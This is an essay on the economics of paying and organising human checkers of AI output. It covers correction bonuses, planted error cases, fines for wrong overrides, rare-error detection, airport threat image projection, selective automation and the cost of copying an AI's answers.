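Underrating the AI can even raise the firm's profit. The firm in the model pays for AI on every project, and workers who ignore that cost tend to take on too many projects and put too little effort into each. The excessive caution that comes from underrating the AI offsets this. An organisation might therefore let its checkers believe that the AI is worse than it is, but it would be relying on them never finding out. Experience doesn't always correct mistaken beliefs about AI. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by the evaluation organisation METR in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools and still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time.

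The people in Yin and colleagues' model care only about pay and effort, but real checkers may also take pride in their work. If that pride comes from correcting errors, they will get less satisfaction as the AI improves and errors become rare, just as they would earn less from a bonus. But someone who enjoys reading films carefully, or would be ashamed not to, has a reason to make an effort even when there is nothing to find. The Wharton summary warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

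The model is too optimistic in assuming that checkers never spoil a correct answer. Suppose a thorough check corrects every AI error but also changes 2% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. At p = 0.01, checking 1,000 answers would fix 10 errors and introduce about 20. No reward for accuracy, however large, would then make checking worthwhile for the person. Such checks could still help flag cases for a senior radiologist, but the organisation would have to pay for something other than the accuracy of the checker's final answer.

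### Why market prices behave differently

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes a related problem in financial markets. Traders can either pay to learn something about an asset's future return or watch its price for free. Informed traders buy when the price is too low, which pushes it up and reveals some of what they know. Random changes in the asset's supply also move the price, so other traders can't work out exactly what the informed ones have learned.

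Without this noise, the price would reveal everything. Each informed trader would then do just as well by following the price instead of doing research. But if they all did so, the price would reveal nothing, and research would be profitable again as long as it wasn't too expensive. The market would therefore have no equilibrium, since traders would want to change their behaviour whether some of them were informed or none were.

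With noise, the market settles where the gains from being informed just cover the cost, and the price is informative but imperfect. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, adding more noise doesn't make the price less informative, because the extra profit opportunities attract just enough new informed traders to compensate.

Incentive collapse resembles this in that people can use an accurate answer without doing the work of improving it. But a market price depends on traders' research for its accuracy, so when they stop, the price becomes less accurate and research is rewarded again. The AI in Yin and colleagues' model stays just as accurate when nobody checks it. Its errors remain as rare as before, so checkers have no new reward for returning, and this can continue indefinitely.

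A forecasting platform could face either problem. If its aggregate consists mostly of human forecasts, copying will make it less accurate and create opportunities for anyone who does original research. If most of the accuracy comes from AI systems that don't rely on human forecasts, people can stop contributing with little visible effect. The operator then has to reward independent work, because the aggregate won't deteriorate enough to create those opportunities.

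### When AI makes careless work cheaper

The same difficulty can arise when people do the work themselves with AI's help. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA, models a firm that can't observe whether a worker is careful. Careful work always succeeds, and careless work sometimes succeeds. The paper assumes that AI saves more effort on careless but passable work than on careful work.

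Suppose a success is worth 30 to the firm. Careful work costs the worker 5 and always succeeds, while careless work costs 3 and succeeds 80% of the time. The worker could get 4 elsewhere. The firm has to pay 10 for a success to make careful work worthwhile, since 10 − 5 equals 0.8 × 10 − 3. The firm then keeps 20 and the worker gets 5. If the firm accepted careless work, it could pay a flat wage of 7 but would keep only 17 on average, so it pays for careful work.

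Suppose AI then reduces the cost of careful work to 4.5 and of careless work to 1. To get careful work, the firm would have to pay 17.5 for a success, and would keep 12.5. It makes more by offering a flat wage of 5 and accepting careless work, which leaves it with 19 on average. The firm then has 19 instead of the 20 it had before AI, and the worker has 4 instead of 5. If the firm could require careful work by contract and verify it, it would pay 8.5 and keep 21.5, more than it could have made before AI.

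What changed is the agency cost, the extra pay needed because the firm can't see effort. If careless work succeeds with probability g, and careful work costs the worker D more than careless work, the agency cost is

D × g / (1 − g)

In the example, it rises from 8 to 14 because D rises from 2 to 3.5. The firm might prefer to do without AI, but Fahn and colleagues point out that employers often can't stop workers from using chatbots. They also find that the switch to careless work is most likely when workers have poor alternatives. Workers with good alternatives already require high pay to stay, and that pay can be enough to make them careful if it depends on success.

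These results come from a theoretical model. Firms whose AI makes careful work much easier could see the opposite effect. In a separate 2025 model, Colliard and Zhao reach a similar result by assuming that better AI raises the chance that careless work succeeds, which corresponds to a rise in g. Fahn and colleagues suggest that their argument extends to people who check an AI's output. For a checker who simply accepts that output, g is 1 − p. The agency cost is then 9 times the cost of checking thoroughly when p is 0.1, and 99 times when p is 0.01.

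## Paying people for the machine errors they catch

An organisation can pay people only for the AI errors they catch, so that it doesn't pay for answers the AI got right without help. It can pay for each real mistake a person corrects, or plant cases where the AI's displayed answer is wrong and pay for correcting those.

### Real errors and planted ones

In the simple model from the previous section, a person who makes an effort e corrects an AI error with probability e, at a cost of e²/2. If the organisation pays R only for correcting a real error, the person expects to gain

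R·p·e − e²/2

The best effort is again Rp, so at p = 0.01 an effort of 0.8 still requires R = 80. But someone who accepts every AI answer now earns nothing, instead of 79.20 a task. At an effort of 0.8, expected pay drops from 79.84 to 80 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.64. Expected pay for that effort stays at 0.64 as the AI improves, because R rises in inverse proportion to p. The theorems on accuracy-based pay don't apply, since this payment depends on the AI's answer as well as on whether the final answer is right.

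Yin and colleagues instead propose turning a randomly chosen share s of the tasks into planted cases and paying a bonus b for each one the person corrects. The person can't tell which tasks are planted, so they choose one level of effort e for every task. Their expected gain is s·b·e − e²/2, which is highest when e = sb. With s = 0.05 and b = 16, effort is 0.8 and expected pay is again 0.64. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the organisation can keep the scheme unchanged as the AI improves.

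At p = 0.01, the organisation now pays about 80 for each real error corrected, compared with 9,980 under rewards for every correct answer. If an uncorrected error costs it 1,000, checking is now worthwhile. But neither scheme makes rare errors easier to find, and once p falls below about 0.0008, this much checking would cost the organisation more than the errors do.

The schemes differ in how often people get paid:

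| | Correction bonus, p = 0.01 | Correction bonus, p = 0.001 | Planted cases, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each payment | 80 | 800 | 16 |
| Average number of tasks per payment | 125 | 1,250 | 25 |
| Chance of earning nothing in 100 tasks | 45% | 92% | 2% |
| Expected pay per task | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Expected pay needed if people dislike risk | 3.20 | 32 | 0.64 |

The last row is for someone who values a payment of w at 4√w, so quadrupling the payment only doubles its value. They still value a bonus of 16 at 16, but the correction bonus has to rise to 400 at p = 0.01 and to 40,000 at p = 0.001. Expected pay then grows without limit as p falls, as it does when people are rewarded for every correct answer. This calculation exaggerates the problem for someone who does thousands of tasks a month, since good and bad luck partly cancel out. Even so, at p = 0.001 a careful person has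 a 45% chance of earning nothing from 1,000 tasks.

Payments for planted cases can also be rare. A share of 0.01 and a bonus of 80 would produce the same effort for the same expected pay and waste fewer tasks. The advantage of planting cases is that the organisation chooses s, whereas p falls whenever the AI improves. Yin and colleagues work out the best share for an organisation that wants the most precise estimate of an average for its money. With a bonus of 16, fixed pay of 0.64 a task and no cost for making the planted cases, their formula gives a share of 4.8%.

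A correction bonus also requires the organisation to find out who was right whenever a person disputes the AI. If a checker finds 8 of the 10 errors in 1,000 answers and wrongly disputes 20 correct ones, someone has to settle 28 disputes. A hospital that already sends disputed films to a senior radiologist can do this, but a labelling company may have nobody who can. Planted cases require more known answers, 50 per 1,000 tasks, but the organisation can prepare them in advance and reuse them with many workers.

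Another drawback of correction bonuses is that people earn more when the AI keeps making mistakes. A clinician who notices that the software misses fractures in one small wrist bone would earn more by correcting each miss than by reporting the pattern to someone who could fix the software. An organisation that pays for corrections should therefore pay well for such reports too.

### Charging for wrong overrides

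The model leaves out the harm done by changing correct answers, but both bonuses encourage people to dispute answers on the slightest suspicion. Suppose a person thinks that the AI's answer has a chance x of being wrong. If they earn R for a justified dispute and pay a fine F for an unjustified one, disputing the answer pays when

x > F / (R + F)

Without a fine, a radiologist gains by disputing the machine's answer whenever x, the chance that the answer is wrong, is above zero. Suppose a justified dispute is worth 1,000 to the hospital and an unjustified one costs it 50 in the radiologist's time. The hospital then wants disputes only when x is above 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. It can give the radiologist the same threshold by setting the fine at 5% of the reward, so a reward of 80 needs a fine of 4. The fine will discourage some effort if closer checking also produces more unjustified disputes.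 If a thorough checker wrongly disputes 2% of correct answers, the reward has to rise to about 89, and the fine to 4.4, to keep effort at 0.8.

Planted cases are especially easy to exploit on yes-or-no questions. Someone who reversed every answer without looking would collect every bonus and earn 0.80 a task, while a careful person earns 0.32 after subtracting the cost of their effort. The organisation can't fine people for wrong overrides on ordinary tasks if it doesn't know the right answers, but it can add cases where it knows the AI is right and fine anyone who changes those answers. If these make up another 5% of tasks, a fine above 9.6 makes reversing everything less profitable than careful checking. The organisation can deduct the fines from bonuses, so nobody owes it money. The problem is smaller when people must supply the right answer from many possibilities, because blind guesses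 rarely succeed.

### Making planted cases hard to spot

Yin and colleagues describe two main ways to make planted cases. The organisation can alter an AI answer before showing it, for example by changing a label or moving the box that the AI drew around an object in an image. This works at any scale, but the altered answers may not resemble the AI's own mistakes. The organisation can also reuse past AI mistakes that people corrected. These don't look artificial because they are real errors, but the supply is limited.

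The collection of past mistakes also leaves out any kind of error that everyone misses. After an update, the AI may make different mistakes from those in the collection. Mixing in altered answers helps with both problems, provided someone knows what the missing kinds of error look like.

The right size for a planted error depends on the task. If the answer is a number, a small change may fall within the range a careful worker would accept, while a large one is obvious. In proofreading, most of the work is finding mistakes, so a planted mistake can be easier to fix than a real one, as long as people have to read just as carefully to find it.

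Workers may still learn to recognise some planted cases. Their effort on an ordinary task is then s′b, where s′ is the probability they assign to that task being planted. If s′ is 0.04 instead of 0.05, effort falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If they can recognise every planted case, they will collect all the bonuses and make no effort on anything else, while the organisation's records show perfect checking. To detect this, the organisation should compare how often people catch planted errors with how often they caught real errors that came to light later.

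### How people respond to bonuses

Yin and colleagues report that their method, which also chooses which cases to send to people, cuts the budget needed for an equally precise estimate by about 80% on opinion survey data and 70% on protein data. They tested it on real data but with simulated workers, so the savings depend on assumptions about how people would behave. The simulation used the effort and cost formulas above and assumed that workers were indifferent to risk. The method still did better than the alternatives when the simulated workers responded only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the organisation expected.

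*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested a related kind of bonus on 180 people in the United States. Each had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves on a second screen that didn't show the AI's answer. One group of 60 earned 6p for each correct answer. A second group earned 3p for each correct answer and a fixed bonus of 3p if they had classified the photograph themselves. The third group also earned 3p for each correct answer, but their bonus was 6p and was available only when the AI's confidence was low. People in every group could earn at most £1.80.

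| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Confidence-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on photographs that favoured people | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy on photographs that favoured the AI | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly led people to classify more photographs themselves, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report a highly significant improvement from the confidence-based bonus, with a t-statistic of 5.04. But the improvement is only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, an ordinary test would give a t-statistic of about 0.5, well within the range of chance. People offered the confidence-based bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying the averages suggests that they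 gave about 15.4 correct answers each, compared with 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the fixed bonus.

The fixed bonus also encouraged copying. People often chose to classify a photograph themselves and then entered the AI's answer. The rate was 45.4% with the fixed bonus, 31.8% with the confidence-based bonus and 17.3% with no bonus. Some of this must have been honest agreement, but some participants wrote that they did it for the money. A bonus for independent correct answers encourages copying because those answers often match the AI's. Bonuses for corrections and planted cases avoid this problem because they pay only for answers that differ from the AI's, but the experiment tested neither.

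In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an ordinary accuracy bonus made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in either of two groups of raters. Raters working without AI were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Raters who had AI help with searches and evidence were right 72.4% of the time with the bonus and 73.3% without it.

### Why people miss rare errors

In the model, people miss errors because they choose not to look hard enough. But people also miss rare things they are trying to find, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

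Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), most studies find that people become more reluctant to report a target as targets become rarer, rather than less able to recognise one. In an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead found that people missed rare targets mainly because their minds wandered. A bonus might make people more willing to report what they see, but it may do less to keep them attentive through a long run of correct machine answers.

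In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, but how often a target appeared mattered more than the reward for finding it. This favours planted cases, which make errors more common, over a bonus for each correction.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planting directly. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, which raised the overall share of displays with a T, and told them after each extra display whether they had been right. The students were working for course credit, so planting can improve detection even without a bonus.

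In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. The more often the researchers planted a letter, the better people got at finding it on ordinary displays, but they got no better at finding a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. An organisation that plants only one kind of AI error may therefore train its checkers to look for that kind. However, these were simple letters with few features in common, and planting one kind of error may help checkers more with other kinds that resemble it.

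False alarms hardly changed in these experiments, but they were very rare to begin with. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, and the bursts also increased false alarms.

Planted cases will probably also lead checkers to raise more false alarms. Suppose a suspicious feature appears on 80% of the films the AI gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. At p = 0.01, the AI is wrong on 7% of films with this feature. If the hospital turns 5% of films into planted cases, that rises to 34%. Checkers then have a much stronger incentive to dispute the AI's answer whenever they see the feature, although the AI is no more likely than before to be wrong on films that weren't planted. The fine for wrong overrides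 has to be large enough to offset this.

Feedback can also make things worse. Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which the low-prevalence effect was stronger, or appeared only, when people were told after every case whether they had been right. Most cases contain no target, so most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A checker who keeps hearing that the AI was right may become reluctant to dispute it, so it may be better to give immediate feedback only on planted cases.

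### Threat images at airports

Airports have the longest public record of planting test cases in people's work, although the idea is older. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately that the threat was fictitious, and the system records whether they found it.

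The evidence that this improves detection is encouraging but limited. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues, who found that detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that hadn't. Performance data from the system are classified, so outside researchers can't easily check how well it works. Differences between the airports, such as training, may also have affected the comparison.

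The system offers less evidence about pay. At many airports, a screener who finds too few of the projected threats must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. This gives screeners an incentive to look carefully, but it is very different from a bonus for each threat found.

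Riz à Porta and colleagues also asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate how realistic 600 of the images were. They judged 34% unrealistic, often because the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would leave it. The share was 65% when the system projected threats onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected them into bags. The airport's screeners had found 88% of the projected threats while working, but unrealistic threats are probably easier to find, so that figure likely overstates how many real threats they would detect.

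The obvious remedy is to project more threats into bags, but the researchers warn against putting all of them there because screeners might then stop paying attention to the trays. Any scheme that plants errors has the same problem, because it gives people a reason to check only the kinds of task where they think one might appear.

A few planted cases give little evidence of how well one person catches errors. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends combining results from many images, drawn from a large and representative library. Using many cases matters most when pay depends on passing a test. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses such a contract, in which annotators who pass get a bonus on top of a base salary. With 20 planted cases and a pass mark of 14, someone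 who catches 80% of errors has a 91% chance of passing, and someone who catches half has a 6% chance. With only five cases and a pass mark of four, those chances are 74% and 19%.

### Time, trust and honesty

Planted cases take up working time. With s = 0.05, one task in 20 produces nothing the organisation can use, or one in 10 if it also plants an equal number of cases on which the AI is right. Planted errors could also be dangerous in a hospital, which would have to use old films or make sure that a planted answer the clinician missed could never reach a patient's record.

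Planting errors also makes the AI look worse than it is. If the AI is wrong on 1% of ordinary tasks and the organisation plants errors on 5% of all tasks, people see wrong answers on almost 6%. They may lose confidence in the AI and start redoing work it does well. If the organisation tells them about each planted error straight afterwards, as airports do, they can judge the AI on its real mistakes.

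Some ways of making errors seem common involve lying. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues falsely told searchers that they had missed targets, which led them to find more of the real ones. An employer that did this would be deceiving people about their performance and would have trouble getting them to believe later feedback. Planting cases doesn't require such lies. The organisation has to hide which cases are planted, but it can disclose how many there are and what it pays for them. In Yin and colleagues' model it has to disclose both, because people choose their effort based on s and b.

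Workers don't necessarily resent being tested with planted cases. Becker and colleagues report that baggage screeners said threat image projection made their work more engaging. But those screeners didn't lose money for each image they missed. If pay depends on planted cases, workers need a way to challenge the answer key, since it may be wrong.

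## Choosing what to automate and how strong an AI to give people

An organisation can also change how hard people work without changing their pay. It can choose how accurate an AI to give them, which cases to send them, and whether they or the AI makes the final decision.

A more accurate AI can make the final answers worse. Under the correction bonus described earlier, a checker's optimal effort is Rp, where p is the AI's error rate. With R at 8 and an AI that is wrong on 10% of cases, effort is 0.8 and 2% of the final answers are wrong. If the organisation switches to an AI that is wrong on 5% of cases and keeps the same bonus, effort falls to 0.4 and 3% of the final answers are wrong. The new AI's error rate would have to be below 2.5% for the final answers to improve.

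That isn't a good reason to keep the weaker AI, because the organisation can raise the bonus instead. Doubling it to 16 restores effort to 0.8 and cuts final errors to 1%, with no increase in expected pay. With planted cases, the bonus doesn't even need to change, so in this model a better AI always helps. Weakening the AI makes sense only if the organisation can't reward checking directly.

### Who makes the final decision

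*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) considers an organisation that can't adjust pay but can decide who has the final say. Suppose a manager and an AI are choosing whom to hire. One candidate is best for the firm, another is the manager's favourite, and some are so bad that nobody would pick one at random. The AI identifies the firm's best candidate with probability 1 − p, and otherwise finds nothing. The manager's effort, e, is the probability that they learn enough to identify their favourite.

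The firm first decides whether the AI or the manager makes the final decision, and the manager then chooses how hard to work. When the AI decides, the manager's favourite gets the job only if the AI has found nobody. When the manager decides, they choose their favourite if they have identified one, and otherwise accept the AI's recommendation.

Say the firm's best candidate is worth 100 to the firm and the manager's favourite is worth 80. The manager values their favourite at 1 and the firm's best candidate at 0.5, and effort costs them e²/2. When the AI decides, the manager's work matters only if the AI fails, so their best effort is p. When the manager decides, success gets them a candidate worth 1 instead of a 1 − p chance of one worth 0.5, so their best effort is 1 − 0.5(1 − p). The firm can then expect:

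| AI identifies the best candidate | Effort if AI decides | Value to firm | Effort if manager decides | Value to firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 80.0 | 1.00 | 80.0 |
| 10% of the time | 0.90 | 74.8 | 0.95 | 76.5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 70.0 | 0.75 | 72.5 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 77.2 | 0.65 | 76.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 90.8 | 0.55 | 84.5 |

Whether the manager or the AI has the final say, the firm does worse with an AI that succeeds half the time than with one that succeeds a tenth of the time, and it would do better still with no AI. The firm should leave the decision to the manager if the AI succeeds less than two thirds of the time. Giving the AI the final say is better than having no AI only if it succeeds more than three quarters of the time.

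These results depend on how much the manager's effort drops when the AI improves. If the manager would work almost as hard with a better AI, the firm should always want the better one. The AI in the model also never recommends a bad candidate, so the manager has no errors to catch. The model therefore describes someone filling gaps in the AI's knowledge better than it describes someone checking the AI's answers.

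Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which recommends options people dislike so that they will work to avoid accepting them. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives Athey's example of an unbiased AI working with a biased manager. The manager might read every application more carefully, but only to make a case for the person they already wanted, so the firm would get more effort but not fairer hiring.

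### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people work less when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that tested people's maths, so he could score every decision. He randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one, and told them how accurate it was. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and up to $20 more for accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the results below come from the other 32.

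| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score including confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference far too large to put down to chance. But they didn't open significantly more of the information in each application, and there isn't good evidence that they made better decisions. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point (p ≈ 0.5). The gap was clearer on the score that accounted for recruiters' confidence, but even there the p-value was about 0.05.

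Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% AI would have done much better without the recruiters, whose changes lowered its accuracy to 74%. If only accuracy mattered, the firm should have let that AI decide. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The instructions described the two AIs with slightly different wording as well as different percentages, so it isn't clear which the recruiters were responding to. The experiment is useful evidence that a better AI can reduce effort, but it doesn't justify choosing a worse one.

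### Automating the cases where the AI is confident

An organisation can let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and send people the rest, instead of weakening the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for choosing how confident the AI must be to decide a case alone, and tests it on fact-checking.

In July 2024, the researchers asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person saw 30 statements and, for each, the probability that it was true according to OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements marked 0.7 were true. People could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

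Let x be the probability the AI shows people, and V(x) the share of statements they then judge correctly. Someone who followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Comparing this with V(x) shows who should decide. At x = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while someone following the AI would have been right 50% of the time. People did better than the AI when x was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range.

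People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 0.5 probability of being true. But this drop in effort explains little of their poor performance when the AI was confident. The main problem was that they trusted their own judgment too much. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's predictions correctly would raise it by only 0.1. Paying people to try harder wouldn't necessarily make them less overconfident.

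Once the researchers had estimated V(x), they could predict the accuracy of other ways of dividing the work without testing each one. These predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the organisation presents it or what else it does with the AI. In September 2024, they tested five designs on new participants, and the results were within 1.6 points of the predictions. The table shows four of these designs and the AI working alone. Its last column averages people's time over all statements, including those they never saw.

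| Who decides | Correct | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People, with the prediction | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| The AI | 73.3% | 0 |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people without the prediction | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people with the prediction | 74.9% | 20.0 |

The fifth design gave people one of three possible probabilities for each statement. They were right 72.5% of the time, so not having the exact figure did not make them less accurate.

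### Why showing the prediction added so little

Agarwal and colleagues favour the design in the last row, but showing people the prediction improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The AI had already decided the cases where its predictions were most informative, and its predictions for the rest were mostly between a third and two thirds, which doesn't tell people much.

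Knowing the exact probability also helps only if V(x) curves upwards. Suppose x is 0.50 for half of the uncertain statements and 0.64 for the other half. If people are right 62% of the time on the first half and 66% on the second, their average accuracy is 64%. People who knew only that x averaged 0.57 were also right about 64% of the time. V(x) was close to a straight line over this range, so hiding the exact figures made almost no difference to accuracy.

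An AI may help people more by showing them evidence than by giving them its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers had an AI check 1,918 sentences, and it was right on 87.7% of them. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so using people's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its conclusion. Showing its conclusion and confidence led people to rely on it too much. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences. The evidence also stopped helping as people gained practice.

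People can add less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues used their estimate of V(x) to predict how the 2024 participants would do alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model was right on 86.4% of statements by itself. The best design would still send people 13.9% of statements, but would improve accuracy by only 0.4 points, or one extra correct answer for every 35 statements people checked. Showing people the model's predictions and letting them decide every statement would reduce accuracy to 83.0%. The model may be more accurate than these figures, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined involved wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

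### Full assistance, selective automation or human-first review

With full assistance, people see the AI's answer on every case and make the final decision. This suits organisations that must have a person decide, and in the fact-checking experiment people with full assistance were more accurate than people working alone. But wrong AI answers can make people less accurate than they would be without help. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading advice cut people's accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0% on an art task and from 51.0% to 43.9% on a dermatology task.

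Full assistance is riskier when people and the AI rely on the same evidence. A clinician and a diagnostic program may both suspect a disease because of the same blood test. If the clinician treats the program's answer as independent confirmation, they count the test twice. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), even a weak AI helps if it and the person share little information. With more overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. If the overlap is very high, the organisation should let either the person or the AI decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues found little correlation between people's judgments and the AI's, so their results may not apply where the overlap is greater.

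Selective automation saves the most human time and had the highest accuracy in both fact-checking experiments. It also lowers the reward needed to motivate effort. In the DeepMind data, the AI was wrong on 12.3% of all sentences but on 39.5% of those it sent to people. In the simple model of pay for correct answers, that difference cuts the reward needed for an effort of 0.8 from 6.5 to 2.0, and the organisation pays it on far fewer sentences.

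The cut-off should also reflect the cost of people's time. Suppose a correct answer is worth $5 more than a wrong one. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a person improved accuracy by 12 percentage points when x was 0.50, which would be worth 60 cents, and by about 7 points when x was 0.57, which would be worth about 35 cents. If a person's check costs 50 cents, it is worth buying only in the first case. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tested policies that learn when to involve people and found that they also became more selective as human input became more expensive.

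The organisation should set the cut-off for which cases go to the AI instead of letting people choose for themselves. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows that when workers bear the effort of doing the work, they will leave cases to the AI that the organisation would be better off having them handle. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a small change in circumstances can switch a worker from doing a task by hand to accepting the AI's answer without checking it.

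In human-first review, people record an answer before they see the AI's. This keeps them working on routine cases, gives the organisation evidence of what they think without the AI, and gives them a chance to catch the AI's confident errors. But it takes much more time. In the fact-checking experiment, people who judged every statement without the AI's predictions spent three times as long as they did when the AI handled the statements it was confident about. The organisation also has to reward the initial answer, or people can enter a quick guess and then copy the AI.

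Agarwal and colleagues argue that collecting people's judgments and combining them with the AI's would add little. The best combination they found was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for selective automation. However, those judgments came from people who had already seen the AI's prediction, so this doesn't directly test asking people before they see it.

### What people stop seeing

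Under selective automation, nobody checks the AI's confident errors. In the DeepMind data, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident. Even perfect checking of the other 280 sentences would have left more than half of the errors uncorrected. If an update or a new kind of case makes the AI overconfident, people will see fewer of its mistakes, so the problem can get worse without anyone noticing.

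The organisation should therefore send people a random sample of the confident cases too. A 5% sample of those 1,638 sentences would contain about 82 sentences and 6 errors. Checking them would correct few mistakes, but over time it would show how often the AI is wrong when it is confident. Mixing in planted errors that look like confident answers would give people a reason to examine the sample carefully. The organisation may need people to check every case where a mistake could have serious consequences, however confident the AI is.

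The random sample also gives people some of the routine practice that automation takes away, though 5% may be too little to maintain their skill. A steady run of hard cases may discourage some volunteers. Paid workers can earn less, because hard cases take longer and people get more of them wrong. At 35 cents for each correct answer, someone who is right 72% of the time on ordinary statements earns about 25 cents a statement. If the organisation sends them only uncertain statements and their accuracy falls to 64%, they earn about 22 cents a statement, and each one takes longer. The organisation should raise the rate when it starts automating the easy cases.

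## Keeping judgments independent of the machine's answer

People who see a machine's answer before giving their own tend to move towards it. If the machine is better than they are, this makes each of them more accurate. But it can make the group less accurate, because the group benefits from independent judgments, which people form from their own evidence before seeing the aggregate or the AI's answer.

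### How copying helps each person and hurts the group

Suppose a machine forecasts a number with an error variance of 1. Twenty people forecast the same number with an error variance of 2.25 each, and their errors are independent of the machine's and of one another's. Each person is less accurate than the machine, but their errors mostly cancel, so the average of all twenty forecasts has an error variance of 2.25/20, or about 0.11.

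Now suppose each person sees the machine's forecast and reports a number halfway between it and their own. The error variance of each report is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2.25, or 0.81, so each report is now more accurate on average than the machine's forecast. But each of the twenty reports contains half of the machine's error, and averaging can't cancel a shared error, so the error variance of the average rises from 0.11 to 0.28.

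The same calculation works for any amount of copying:

| Weight people put on the machine | Error variance of each person | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

People make their own forecasts most accurate by giving the machine's answer a weight of 0.69, but when they do this, the group's error variance is more than four times what it was without copying. The best weight for the group is only 0.10, and the organisation can apply that itself after collecting independent forecasts.

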